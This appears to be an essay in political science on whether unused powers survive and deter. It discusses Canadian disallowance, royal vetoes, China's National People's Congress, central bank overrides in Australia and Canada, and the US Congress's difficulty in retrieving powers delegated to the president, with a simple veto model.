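In the spring of 1937, an observer could have cited both conscious disuse and the responsible minister's public repudiation as evidence that the power was lost, and would have been proved wrong within five months. Albert can fairly answer that 13 years is a short time. Even so, the episode shows that a minister's disavowal offers little protection once a province does something the federal government badly wants to stop.

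Dalwood objects that politicians have never repudiated disallowance in the sustained and explicit way that Albert's theory requires. In 1971 the federal government offered to abolish it as part of a constitutional package that Quebec rejected. Ten years later the provinces insisted on the notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature override certain constitutional rights, and the federal government withdrew its offer. The 1982 settlement included both powers. Dalwood infers that the politicians kept disallowance deliberately, as a check on the new clause. That inference is reasonable, though they could have kept the power to bargain with and not planned to use it.

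The reply that no government has renounced the power now needs some qualification. The British Columbia wing of the governing Liberal Party proposed that the government disallow provincial laws that invoked the notwithstanding clause before court challenges had run their course (Liberal Party of Canada, *Selected Resolutions*, 2026). When a member from Quebec asked about the proposal in March 2026, the minister Joël Lightbound answered that disallowance "will not be used by this government" (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #100 of the 45th Parliament, 1st session*). The party's members rejected the resolution in April (CKPG Today, *Liberals adopt policy to restrict kids from social media*, 2026). Lightbound's answer applies only to the present government and is milder than Lapointe's, because he didn't say that the power had ceased to exist.

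If a cabinet did disallow a law, the courts would have the 1938 ruling to follow, and provincial officials would probably obey the courts. The obstacle is getting ministers to disallow it in the first place, since they would lose votes at the next election, above all in Quebec. They would also have to act within one year. A lawsuit can easily take longer than that, so a government that waited for the courts might lose its chance.

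### Must a power be used to survive?

Canada's experience seems to support the common advice to use a power or lose it, though Eric Wilkinson disputes this in *Combating Canada’s Notwithstanding Clause* (Blog of the APA, 2025). Section 26 of Canada's 1867 constitution allows a government to enlarge the Senate. Nobody had used it before 1990, and some scholars considered it a dead letter. That year, Prime Minister Brian Mulroney used it to add eight senators and pass a sales tax. The Queen had to approve the extra seats and the Senate had to admit the new members, and the constitution clearly set out what each had to do.

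The notwithstanding clause has also returned to use. Wilkinson counts 18 appearances in provincial legislation between 1982 and 2018, with none from 2005 until 2018, and 13 uses since. The title of Albert's 2018 chapter, *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause*, classed it as a disused power in the year that provinces began to revive it, though the subtitle was about how to revive it. Wilkinson adds that each use makes the next one less controversial, and this part of the advice holds up best.

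A monarch can also lose a power by trying to use it. In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium told his prime minister that he could not in good conscience sign a law permitting abortion, and asked the government to find a way to enact it without him. The constitution let ministers take over if the king was unable to reign. They declared him unable, signed the law themselves, and called Parliament, which restored him within two days. In 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg announced that he would not approve a law on euthanasia. Parliament amended the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval, only his formal proclamation, and Henri signed the amendment. In both cases, the government and a parliamentary majority wanted to enact the law and had a legal way to do so despite the monarch's refusal.

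People might have tolerated a refusal from these monarchs if they had been used to royal refusals, so a defender of regular use could argue that the monarchs had waited too long. But frequent refusals might instead have provoked the same reform sooner.

Liechtenstein's monarchy, by contrast, has kept its veto. In 2011 Hereditary Prince Alois, who runs the country on his father's behalf, said he would veto a proposal to legalise abortion if voters approved it in a referendum. They narrowly rejected it, so he never had to. Campaigners then proposed to abolish the veto over referendum results. In July 2012 about 76% of voters chose to keep it, which gave fresh public support to a power Alois had only threatened to use. He had warned that his family would withdraw from politics if he lost, so we can't tell from the result how many voters liked the veto and how many only wanted to keep the prince.

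### Powers that worked when someone tried them

Victor Emmanuel III of Italy had plenty of help when he dismissed Benito Mussolini in 1943, unlike Baudouin and Henri, who stood alone against their governments. He had kept the legal right to dismiss Mussolini since appointing him prime minister in 1922, but did not use it even in 1924, when Fascists murdered the opposition politician Giacomo Matteotti. By July 1943 the Allies had landed in Sicily and bombed Rome. On the night of 24 July Mussolini's Fascist Grand Council voted 19 to 8 to ask the king to resume command of the armed forces. The next day the king told Mussolini that Marshal Pietro Badoglio would replace him, and the Carabinieri, Italy's military police, arrested Mussolini as he left.

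The king's right to dismiss Mussolini had been useless in 1924 but worked in 1943, mostly because the armed forces had changed their minds. The king needed the Carabinieri and the army to obey, and the Fascist militia to stay in its barracks. Soldiers and Carabinieri had sworn loyalty to him, senior officers had planned the arrest, and many Italians wanted to get out of a losing war. The militia didn't fight, probably because its leader was already in custody and the party's own council had turned against him. German troops had no such reasons to respect the king's decision, and in September they freed Mussolini and installed him as ruler of northern Italy.

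Under Australia's constitution, ministers hold office during the governor-general's pleasure, but no governor-general dismissed a prime minister until 11 November 1975. The opposition had used its Senate votes to hold up the government's budget for weeks, and Prime Minister Gough Whitlam refused to call a general election. The governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed Whitlam. He gave no warning because he feared Whitlam would ask the Queen to dismiss him first. Kerr then appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, as prime minister on condition that Fraser pass the budget and call an election.

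Kerr needed the public service to take instructions from Fraser, the Senate to release the money, and Whitlam to leave office. Officials had a clear constitutional text to follow. Fraser's senators had good reason to pass the budget now that he was prime minister, and they did so that afternoon. The House of Representatives, where Whitlam still had a majority, voted no confidence in Fraser, but Kerr refused to receive the Speaker with the news until he had dissolved Parliament. Whitlam was furious, but he accepted that he was out of office and fought the election, which Fraser won by a landslide. If Fraser had lost, the dismissal would have kept Whitlam out of office for about a month. Kerr faced protests for the rest of his term and left early, in 1977. His case fits Albert's idea of dormancy well, because the power to dismiss a prime minister still worked even though disuse had made its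 use shocking.

The British government took a smaller risk in January 2023, when it first used section 35 of the Scotland Act 1998. This section lets a British minister stop a bill of the Scottish Parliament before royal assent, on limited grounds such as harm to the working of laws outside that parliament's control. The minister, Alister Jack, used it to block a bill that would have made it easier for people to change their legal gender. His order barred the Scottish Parliament's Presiding Officer from sending the bill for assent. Only the Presiding Officer had to comply, and complying required no action.

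It probably helped that the power was narrow. Scott found that in 1975 officials had proposed letting a British minister block almost any bill in a Scottish assembly before members could debate it. A lawyer in the Lord Advocate's office called the idea "quite unacceptable". The 1998 Act gave ministers a much smaller power, with stated grounds and a short deadline, so the Scottish government could test the order in court. It did, lost in December 2023, and decided not to appeal.

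## Powers never used: rubber-stamp legislatures and central bank overrides

British ministers had held the power to block Scottish bills under section 35 of the Scotland Act for more than twenty years before Alister Jack used it in 2023. In 2022, the absence of section 35 orders could have been explained in two ways. Drafters in Edinburgh may have avoided provisions that ministers might block because they knew about the power. Or ministers in London may have become too nervous to use it, in which case the drafters could ignore it.

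In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich named the first explanation the rule of anticipated reactions. Delegates work out what would get them overruled and avoid doing it, so nobody has to overrule them. One of his examples was a remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a quarrel over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had missed most of the public's influence. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to possible moves, and they avoided further reversals by guessing correctly.

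Friedrich's rule requires at least one reversal as evidence of influence, and Crowe had supplied one. If a principal has never reversed anything, the rule supports no conclusion, and the absence of reversals cannot refute the claim that "they obey in advance." The same problem arises with officials who almost never overrule a computer's recommendation.

### A veto on a line from 0 to 10

Suppose a town has a ten-acre park, and the council lets a parks director propose how much of it to use for paid parking. The council wants 2 acres of parking, there are 5 now, and the director wants all 10 because parking pays for everything else he does. The council can veto any change, and parking then stays at 5 acres. But a veto also causes the council trouble, which might be a strike by the parks staff or a month of bad press. Let k be the number of extra acres of parking the council would accept to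 avoid that trouble. The director knows k.

If the council vetoes a proposal, it ends up with 3 acres more than it wants and the veto adds k to its loss, for a total of 3 + k. If it accepts a proposal of x acres, where x is more than 2, it loses x − 2. It therefore accepts anything up to 5 + k acres, assuming it says yes when the two losses are equal. The director proposes 5 + k acres or 10 acres, whichever is smaller.

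| Cost of a veto (k) | Director proposes | Acres more than the council wants | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | None |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | None |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | None |

The council's minutes show no veto in any of the three cases. When k is 0, the director can't add a single space. When k is 5, he turns the whole park into a car park, just as he would if the council had no veto. Control has passed from the council to the director, although the rules and the voting record are the same.

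Even with a free veto, the council can't get the 2 acres it wants, because refusing a change only preserves what is already there. To get them, it would have to make its own proposal or find another director. The example simplifies a model that the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978. The council approves proposals with full knowledge, unlike the garden-centre owner, who approved them out of ignorance.

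Vetoes start to appear when the director has to guess k. Suppose he thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 5. If he asks for 5 acres, he gets 5. If he asks for 10, he gets 10 half the time and 5 when the council refuses. So he should ask for 10 unless a refusal would hurt him in some other way, such as getting him fired. A record with no vetoes therefore suggests that the delegate either knows the principal's limit very well or has something to lose by testing it. William III's refusal of royal assent to five bills may likewise have shown only that Parliament couldn't yet predict him.

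### Did Congress control the Federal Trade Commission?

In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, sued the largest oil and cereal companies and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Members of Congress held few hearings critical of the commission until 1979, when they began to oppose it. One congressman called it a "rogue agency gone insane". Over the next two years Congress stopped the advertising rule and the most controversial investigations, and gave itself a veto over the commission's rules.

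Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tested this view against the opposite one, that Congress had been in control all along. Their earlier magazine article, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, explains how Congress could control an agency it seemed to ignore. Committees reward agencies through their budgets and influence who is appointed to run them. Committee staff keep in touch with agencies informally, and constituents complain when something goes wrong. Hearings take a lot of time, so members save them as a "club behind the door" for agencies that step out of line. If this works, hearings will be rare and rather perfunctory, which critics had cited as proof that nobody was in charge.

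Both theories predict few hearings, but they differ on whether the commission's work should change when its overseers' opinions do, so Weingast and Moran tested that. They measured opinions with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives to members of Congress. These scores alone correctly predicted 82% of senators' votes on issues concerning the commission. As the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the commission became more liberal from 1964 to 1976, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under newer consumer laws such as the Truth in Lending Act and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law protecting small businesses.

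After the 1976 election almost the whole subcommittee changed. Its members' average service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7, and only two of the six had sat on it before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average score fell from 57 to 26, while the Senate's fell from 46 to 38. On this account, the commission had kept following the old subcommittee's wishes rather than escaping Congress's control, and the new subcommittee punished it for that.

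Two critics replied in letters to the magazine *Regulation*, published under the title *Politics and Economic Inefficiency*. Paul Chassy, of Catholic University's law school, found the liberal scores too crude because Wendell Ford, the subcommittee's new chairman, had a low score but a good record on consumer protection. Chassy thought Robinson-Patman cases fell because a particular chairman left the commission, and consumer cases fell because the commission had begun writing general rules instead of suing companies one at a time. Robert Katzmann, of the Brookings Institution, objected that Weingast and Moran had ignored the House of Representatives and looked mostly at one Senate subcommittee. The subcommittee's turnover coincided with better business lobbying and a public that was losing faith in regulation, and either could have moved Congress and the commission in the same direction.

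Weingast and Moran answered that the commission's staff could invent freely because Congress decided which of their inventions survived. They also argued that lawyers' professional habits, which Katzmann had emphasised, couldn't explain why the mix of cases changed from year to year. That is a fair point against Katzmann's theory, but it doesn't answer his objection, since public opinion also changes from year to year.

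The lawyer William Kovacic, who worked at the commission, studied its antitrust cases and also rejected the runaway theory. But his evidence, as summarised in Regulation's *"Runaway Bureaucracy" Revisited*, makes the case less useful as an example of silent control. For most of the 1970s, members of Congress loudly demanded what the commission did, so it had little need to anticipate their wishes. In 1973 Senator Ted Stevens told its incoming chairman that he hoped he would be "a real zealot". Congress raised the budget for the commission's competition work from about $7.8 million in 1969 to roughly $32 million in 1980.

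Whittington and Carpenter raise a wider objection in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*. They think the debate overlooks the possibility that Congress neither hands over a power deliberately nor abandons it, but acquiesces because the executive acted first and reversing the action would be hard. Their test is whether a change would have happened at the same time and in the same form if the president or the agency hadn't acted unprompted. If it wouldn't have, the executive had some power of its own, even if Congress was content with the result. The council in the middle row of the table acquiesces in this sense. It could stop the director and prefers not to, but there would be no 7-acre car park if he hadn't proposed one.

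Later work has more data on what happens when Congress does intervene. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from inspectors' reports, lists by Congress's audit office and newspaper editorials. He checked whether Congress held a hearing on each problem within a year and whether the problem recurred the year after. Problems that got a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar problems that didn't. One hearing concerned the road safety agency, which Congress had ordered to build a database of accident claims after failed Firestone tyres killed more than a hundred people. The agency was slow to act, but it finished the first phase nine months after members of a House subcommittee criticised its head in 2002.

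Feinstein also found that committees hold hearings mostly when Congress could credibly follow up with a law. This makes the 18.5% hard to extend to agencies that committees leave alone, because Congress may not be able to credibly threaten a law in those cases. A committee may also avoid a hearing to protect an agency, fearing that the hearing would provoke the full Congress into passing a law the committee dislikes. A lack of hearings may then mean that Congress as a whole has lost control to its own committee.

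### China's National People's Congress

China's constitution calls the National People's Congress the highest organ of state power. It gives the congress the power to amend the constitution, pass laws, approve the budget, elect the president, and remove the president or the premier. Nearly 3,000 deputies meet for a week or two each March, and a Standing Committee of fewer than 200 does most of the legislative work the rest of the year. The full congress has never voted down a bill. In 2018 deputies abolished the president's two-term limit by 2,958 votes to 2, and in 2023 they gave Xi Jinping a third term by 2,952 votes to 0.

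The Communist Party has several ways to prevent a refusal long before the vote. Citizens directly elect only the township and county congresses. Each level then elects the one above it, and the Party vets candidates along the way, so most national deputies are Party members and few are likely to disagree strongly with its leaders. A group of thirty deputies may propose a bill, but a presidium decides whether the congress will consider it, and Party leaders approve important bills before deputies see them.

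A seat is also valuable. Rory Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament*, compared companies whose chief executives were deputies with similar companies whose chief executives weren't. A seat added about 1.5 percentage points to a company's yearly returns and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin. The Party has chosen deputies who already agree with it, and a deputy who votes no risks losing something valuable. Either would be enough to keep the legislature from rejecting the Party's proposals.

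Deputies came closest to a revolt on 3 April 1992, when the government asked them to approve the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze. The dam would flood the homes of more than a million people, and engineers had argued about it for decades. 1,767 deputies voted in favour, 177 voted against, 664 abstained and 25 didn't vote. About a third of those present had withheld their support, and the government built the dam anyway. The vote is good evidence that many deputies disliked the project and could say so without serious consequences. It is weaker evidence that they had power, although losing the support of a third of such a carefully chosen assembly might make a leader more cautious about similar projects.

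The Standing Committee has used its power to reject a government bill. In April 1999 the government proposed to amend the highway law so that a fuel tax could replace the road maintenance fees that vehicle owners paid. Some members worried that farmers would pay the tax on diesel for machines that never used a highway. Seventy-seven members voted for the amendment, 6 voted against and 42 abstained. It needed the votes of more than half of the committee's 154 members, so it failed by one vote. A revised version passed that October, and the tax began in 2009.

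Friedrich's condition is met here, at least for the Standing Committee. Ministries had seen a bill fail, so they had a reason to count votes before submitting the next one. But the lesson probably didn't extend far beyond subjects like road funding. Members could vote against a fuel tax without seeming to challenge the Party's leaders, but a vote against the leaders' choice of president would have looked like a challenge. Because the risk of a veto depends on the subject, an assembly can have some power over fuel taxes without having any over who becomes president.

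Most of the disagreement happens before anyone votes. In *Authoritarian Gridlock?*, Truex (2020) compared China's published legislative plans with the dates on which laws from the Hu Jintao era passed. Of these laws, 48% missed their planned period, and about 12% took more than ten years. Truex attributes the delays to conflict within the ruling group, where a ministry that expects to lose from a law can hold it up. He also finds that public attention can end the deadlock. Work on a food safety law, for instance, sped up after contaminated milk powder poisoned large numbers of babies in 2008.

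In *Policy Coalition Building in an Authoritarian Legislature*, Xiaobo Lü, Mingxing Liu and Feiyue Li (2020) studied China's national congress, and the advisory body that meets alongside it, from 1983 to 2007. They argue that officials use the two assemblies to gather support for policies that other parts of the government resist. On this view, deputies matter as allies in disputes between officials, even if they never defeat anyone in a vote.

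Both studies give good reason to think that decisions aren't made at the final vote, but neither shows that the congress could overrule a united Party leadership. A ministry that delays a bill for ten years is using its own influence inside the government, and it could do much the same without the congress.

### Estonia in 1988

Estonia's Supreme Soviet had shown even less independence. Estonia was then one of the fifteen Soviet republics, and voters had elected its deputies in 1985 from ballots that listed one candidate for each seat. The Soviet constitution described each republic as a sovereign state and gave it the right to leave the union, but nobody expected the deputies to act on this.

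In the autumn of 1988 the Soviet leadership published constitutional amendments that would have strengthened Moscow's hold over the republics. In Estonia, a republic of about 1.5 million people, a new mass movement called the Popular Front campaigned against them, and around 860,000 people signed a petition. Vaino Väljas, who had become head of the Estonian Communist Party that June, was sympathetic. On 16 November Estonia's Supreme Soviet declared, by 258 votes to 1 with 5 abstentions, that Estonian law came first in Estonia and that changes to Soviet law would apply there only with its approval. Moscow declared the decision invalid ten days later, but the deputies didn't withdraw it. Lithuania and Latvia made similar declarations the following year.

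The deputies were the same people who had approved everything before, and they still voted almost unanimously, but their expectations of one another had changed. Suppose all 100 members of an assembly privately want to vote no, but each will do so only if at least 40 others will too, because a small group of rebels would be punished. If everyone expects to be alone, all 100 vote in favour. If a petition or a sympathetic leader convinces each of them that 40 others are ready, all 100 vote against. The risk to each member of voting no falls as more members join in, so it can drop sharply within weeks without any sign of this in earlier votes.

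A compliant assembly can be useful at such a moment because it already exists. It has members, a hall, rules for counting votes, and a legal claim to speak for the country, all of which a crowd in a square would have to improvise. The Estonian deputies didn't start the movement, though, and might have voted differently if they had expected Mikhail Gorbachev to send troops. The Chinese congress has the same kind of hall and rules, but for now it has no leader like Väljas.

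### Overruling a central bank

Australia's government can overrule its central bank, the Reserve Bank of Australia, but has never done so. The power goes back to the Depression, when the treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to spend more. The chairman of the Commonwealth Bank, which then acted as the central bank, refused to lend the government the money, and the government couldn't force him to. According to CPSA's *Section 11 keeps the Reserve Bank's economic wizardry in check*, Ben Chifley's Labor government created the override in 1945, and his political opponent Robert Menzies kept it in the Reserve Bank Act of 1959.

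Section 11 of that Act makes an override deliberately awkward. The government and the bank must first fail to agree. The governor-general then issues an order on ministers' advice, and the government must give both Houses of Parliament the order, along with its own and the bank's accounts of the disagreement. In *Senate Economics Legislation Committee submission on Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms)*, Grudnoff (2024) argues on behalf of the Australia Institute, a think tank, that everyone then knows whom to blame for the result. In the terms of the park example, the law sets a high k so that ministers will override the bank only when they badly want to.

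In 2023 an independent review of the bank made abolishing this power its first recommendation. The government agreed and introduced a bill that November. Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, defended the idea before a Senate committee (Parliament of Australia, *Views on the bill*). He noted that nobody had ever used the power and similar countries had nothing like it. Parliament could still overrule the bank by passing a law, and he thought it unhealthy to set ministers directly against the bank. The reviewers had also warned that countries where governments interfered with interest rates tended to end up with higher inflation.

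Several people who had worked with the power wanted to keep it. Johnston reports in *Former governors want power to overrule RBA to stay* that Ian Macfarlane, the bank's governor from 1996 to 2006, told the committee it would be valuable in "once or twice a century" conflicts. Without it, he said, a government in a crisis would have to rush a law through Parliament. His predecessor, Bernie Fraser, called it a "safety valve" and expected politicians to invent worse ways of controlling the bank if they lost it. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute thought they might pressure board members in private. Peter Costello, a former treasurer, also saw no reason to abolish the power. In 1996 Costello and Macfarlane had signed a joint statement in which the government promised to respect the bank's independence, and neither seems to have thought the override contradicted that promise.

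Disuse alone is weak evidence that a power has no effect, because a power that deterred perfectly would never be used either. Macfarlane said the override power was "definitely on people's minds" in his time, according to the Citizens Party, a small party that campaigned to keep it. Michele Bullock, the governor in 2024, told senators that she didn't believe it affected how the board operated, in testimony that the Australian Greens quoted in their dissenting report. Each may be right about a different decade. Neither statement is strong evidence of whether the power deterred anyone, since board members could have thought about it without changing any interest rate, and a serving governor has good reason to deny that it influences her.

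De Brouwer is right that Parliament could still act, but this understates how much harder passing a law would be than using section 11. Australian governments often lack a Senate majority, so a government that had to pass a law would often need votes from other parties, possibly while markets were falling. Under section 11 it needs only the agreement of its own ministers, and it must be willing to publish its reasons.

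The reform bill shows how slow the other route can be. The government spent a year looking for Senate votes. In September 2024 the Greens offered theirs if the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, would use section 11 to cut interest rates, and he refused. The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure* (2024) reported that the two parties agreed on the last sitting day of the year to pass the bill without abolishing the override. In Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024), the part on the bank's independence repeals only a subsection about keeping the government informed, and moves that duty elsewhere. The amendment numbers in that part skip from 1 to 3, presumably because the second would have repealed the override.

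So Australia's power survived with fresh political support, as the Liechtenstein veto did in 2012, but the treasurer who held it had tried to get rid of it and had just turned down a request to use it. He may have been right to refuse, because cutting interest rates to win votes for a bill is close to the abuse that central bank independence exists to prevent. His refusal shows that he wouldn't use the power for that purpose, but we still don't know whether he would use it in a depression.

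Canada's finance minister has a similar power, which no minister has used either. Its history supports Macfarlane's warning about improvised laws. In 1961 John Diefenbaker's government fell out with the governor of the Bank of Canada, James Coyne, and had no legal way to instruct him. It introduced a bill declaring his job vacant. The House of Commons passed it, the Senate rejected it, and Coyne resigned the next day. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, accepted the job on the understanding that the government could direct the bank if they seriously disagreed, and that a governor who couldn't in good conscience carry out the direction should resign.

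Parliament wrote the directive power into law in 1967. The minister must consult the governor, get the cabinet's approval, and publish a written directive that specifies exactly what the bank must do and for how long. Because people expect a governor who receives a directive to resign, the government would lose its central banker and face a public dispute. This might make ministers too reluctant to use the power. It might also make the governor, who would lose the job, more willing to compromise. Both sides therefore have a reason to settle their differences before the minister issues a directive.

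### Telling deterrence from decay

If an unused power still works, delegates should sometimes visibly back down because of it, for example by withdrawing a proposal. In 2006 China's leaders kept a property law off the agenda of the full congress after Gong Xiantian, a law professor at Peking University, attacked the draft as a betrayal of socialism. A later version passed in 2007 by 2,799 votes to 52. Someone evidently had the power to stop the first version, but probably not the deputies. The loudest opponents were Marxist scholars outside the congress, and the leaders may have worried more about a public argument over socialism than about losing a vote. When a delegate withdraws a proposal, it helps to ask whose objection came first and whom the delegate consulted before trying again.

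Concessions are more common than withdrawals and easier to fake. When the Chinese government revised its highway bill after losing by one vote, the committee had clearly forced it to reconsider. But suppose the parks director knows that the council will accept 7 acres and first announces that he wants 9. After some protests he comes down to 7, which is what he would otherwise have proposed. His retreat shows that the council's limit is below 9 acres. To measure how much the council gained, one would need to know what he planned before he started bargaining, which an early draft or an internal budget might show.

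It is harder for a delegate to fake a response to a change in the principal's wishes. Suppose an election brings in councillors who want 6 acres of parking instead of 2. A veto would leave them with 5, only 1 acre from what they want, so they will accept up to 7 + k. The director's proposal rises from 5 to 7 acres if k is 0 and from 7 to 9 if k is 2. If k is 5, it stays at 10 because he was already proposing the amount he wanted. A delegate who never changes course when the principal's wishes change is probably not paying attention to them.

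A small change in the principal's wishes can mislead, though, because the agent's proposal won't move unless the change alters what the principal would refuse. If the new councillors want 4 acres instead of 2, they are still worse off with every extra acre above 5, so they will accept exactly what the old ones did. The director's proposal then stays the same for any value of k, even when the veto is free and he is watching the council closely.

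They also have to change for reasons that don't affect the delegate directly, which was Katzmann's concern about the Federal Trade Commission. The turnover of 1977 is closer to a clean test than earlier years because the Senate also cut the subcommittee from fourteen members to six, for reasons that had little to do with consumer policy. Weingast and Moran's estimates stop in 1976, but they also describe the next three years. In their account, the commission didn't adjust to its new overseers. It had many cases under way, and its new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been a senior aide on the parent committee under the old leadership. Congress had to resort to sanctions, which worked. Vetoes become visible when a delegate misjudges a principal that can still stop it, as the commission did.

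This test is least useful for central banks. Parliaments made them independent so that interest rates wouldn't follow ministers' changing wishes, and a bank that ignores a new treasurer is usually doing its job. The override is meant for the rare conflict that Macfarlane described, and Australia's only clear example of one, Theodore's, came before the power existed. Whether the Treasury has a draft of the order might be a better guide to whether section 11 still works.

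## When the delegate can block its own removal: Congress and the president

The US Congress usually needs the president's consent to take back a power it has given to presidents, because repealing a law takes another law, which the president can veto. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch calls this the retrieval problem. An Australian government, by contrast, can overrule its central bank without the bank's consent.

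### Fifty-one senators to give, sixty-seven to take back

With every member present, 218 of the 435 representatives and 51 of the 100 senators can pass a bill that gives the president a new power, and presidents seldom veto such bills. If the same majorities later want the power back, the president can veto their bill, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. So 34 senators can keep the power with the president even if the other 501 members of Congress want it back. For most ordinary bills, the gap between the votes needed to grant a power and the votes needed to take it back is narrower, because Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate.

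Diedrich (2026), in *Delegation Running Ratchet*, credits several earlier scholars with noticing this. One was Vikram Amar, who pointed out in 1996 that the president has a "dual role", receiving the power and then taking part in deciding whether to give it back.

How far the president can go also depends on whether Congress can limit the delegated power or only end it. Suppose the president may set a tariff during an emergency, and the rate would otherwise be 2%. Sixty-six senators want 2% and the other 34 want 10%. Each prefers whichever rate is closer to their own, and the House would override any veto. If Congress can only end the emergency or leave it alone, the president can safely set the tariff at 18%. The 34 are then as far from what they want as they would be at 2%, so they have no reason to vote to override a veto. But if Congress can write a bill that caps the tariff at 3%, all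 100 senators prefer that to 18%. The highest rate the president can defend against such bills is 10%, because the 34 will not vote for anything lower.

In this example, Congress therefore does better by threatening to narrow the power than to end it. Even so, the result is 10%, although a group of senators just one vote short of two-thirds wants 2%.

### How Congress lost its own veto

Congress used to protect itself with the legislative veto, a provision in a law that let one or both chambers cancel a use of the delegated power by majority vote, without the president's signature. For instance, one immigration law let the Attorney General suspend a person's deportation and let either chamber overturn that decision.

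Congress put a similar term in the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers (2026), in *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks*, trace the Act to 1970, when President Nixon used the emergency terms of a Civil War law about feed and forage to pay for military action in Cambodia. The Senate began to list every emergency power Congress had handed over and never recovered. The resulting Act ended four ongoing emergencies and cut off powers under some 470 provisions of federal law. It also let Congress end any future emergency by a concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers by simple majority and never goes to the president.

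In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled on the immigration veto in *INS v. Chadha*. The House had voted to deport Jagdish Chadha, a former student who had overstayed his visa, after the Attorney General had let him stay. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal position only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. It struck down the veto but left the Attorney General's power standing, so the delegation, in Diedrich's phrase, "survived supercharged". Congress had agreed to delegate a power it could check by majority vote, but the ruling removed that check.

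Two years later, Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to comply with the ruling. Congress can now end an emergency only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), presidents have declared 91 emergencies under the Act, and more than half are still in effect, including one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran.

The veto is only part of the explanation. The Act requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end, and no president can prevent these meetings. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told the Inquirer that Congress became lax about using even the oversight powers it had left.

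Congress made a serious attempt to end an emergency in 2019. It had refused President Trump most of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so he declared an emergency that let him use military funds. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. Under the 1976 procedure, the first two votes would have ended the emergency. Congress tried again that autumn, with the same result.

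### The justices disagree

The Supreme Court faced the retrieval problem in a case about tariffs. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, then imposed tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. The total on most Chinese goods reached 145% for a time. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" importation during an emergency. Small businesses and a group of states sued. On 20 February 2026, six of the nine justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs.

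Three of them reached that result through an ordinary reading of the text. Three others, including Gorsuch, applied the major questions doctrine, under which an official who claims an extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly granted it. Only Gorsuch made the difficulty of retrieving power a main reason for the doctrine. He compared Congress to a private principal, who can withdraw an agent's authority when the agent oversteps. He wrote that once a court reads a doubtful law as giving the president a power, that power "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve." A future president could use the same reading to tax imported petrol cars in the name of climate change, and Gorsuch asked what president would willingly give up that power. Amar (2026) observes in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine* that Gorsuch returned to the point several times when answering his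 colleagues.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, in reply to Chief Justice John Roberts, who had written that only a veto-proof majority could restrain the power the president was claiming. Kavanaugh's argument applies equally to Gorsuch. Congress, he wrote, "is not a helpless bystander". It approves most spending every year, so either chamber can refuse to pay for a policy it dislikes. The Senate can also hold up the president's nominees, and committees can investigate. Gorsuch had conceded part of this, allowing that Congress might use money to influence a president or even to talk him out of a veto.

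Their disagreement depends largely on what happens when Congress and the president can't agree. The delegated power continues if they don't pass a repeal, but the money stops if they don't pass a spending bill, and a single chamber can cause that by refusing to pass one. Kavanaugh is right that this gives Congress leverage the president can't veto. But as he admitted, Congress packages many kinds of spending together, so a chamber that wants to stop one policy may have to hold up money for things that it and its voters want.

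Tariffs are also an awkward case for Kavanaugh's argument, because they bring money in. Congress could forbid customs officers to spend their working hours collecting them, but only through a bill that the president would have to sign. National Review, a conservative magazine, called his reliance on the yearly spending bills a fallacy. Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Decision Does Little to Check Trump’s Unilateral Actions* adds that the administration has cancelled or delayed spending that Congress ordered and moved money between agencies. Moving money can give a president funds that Congress has refused, as it did for the border wall, but cancelling spending does not.

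### Which powers are easiest to recover

Some delegations are much easier to reverse than others. Diedrich ranks them by whether the person holding the power can also veto its return, and by what Congress can do without that person's help.

| Who holds the power, and on what terms | Example | How hard it is to recover |
|---|---|---|
| The president, or an official the president can dismiss at will | The 1977 emergency law; the Interior Secretary's rules for public land | Hardest |
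| An agency whose members the president can't freely dismiss | A commission that reviews mine safety cases | Easier, since the president gains less by defending its power |
| The president, subject to a legislative veto | Emergencies under the original 1976 Act | Easier until 1983 |
| The president, for a fixed time | A temporary import surcharge lasting up to 150 days | Easier, since each use ends by itself |
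| The executive, using money that Congress votes each year | Programmes that can't raise their own revenue | Easier, since Congress can withhold the money |
| Courts, states, private parties or Congress's own agencies | The Congressional Budget Office | No special difficulty |

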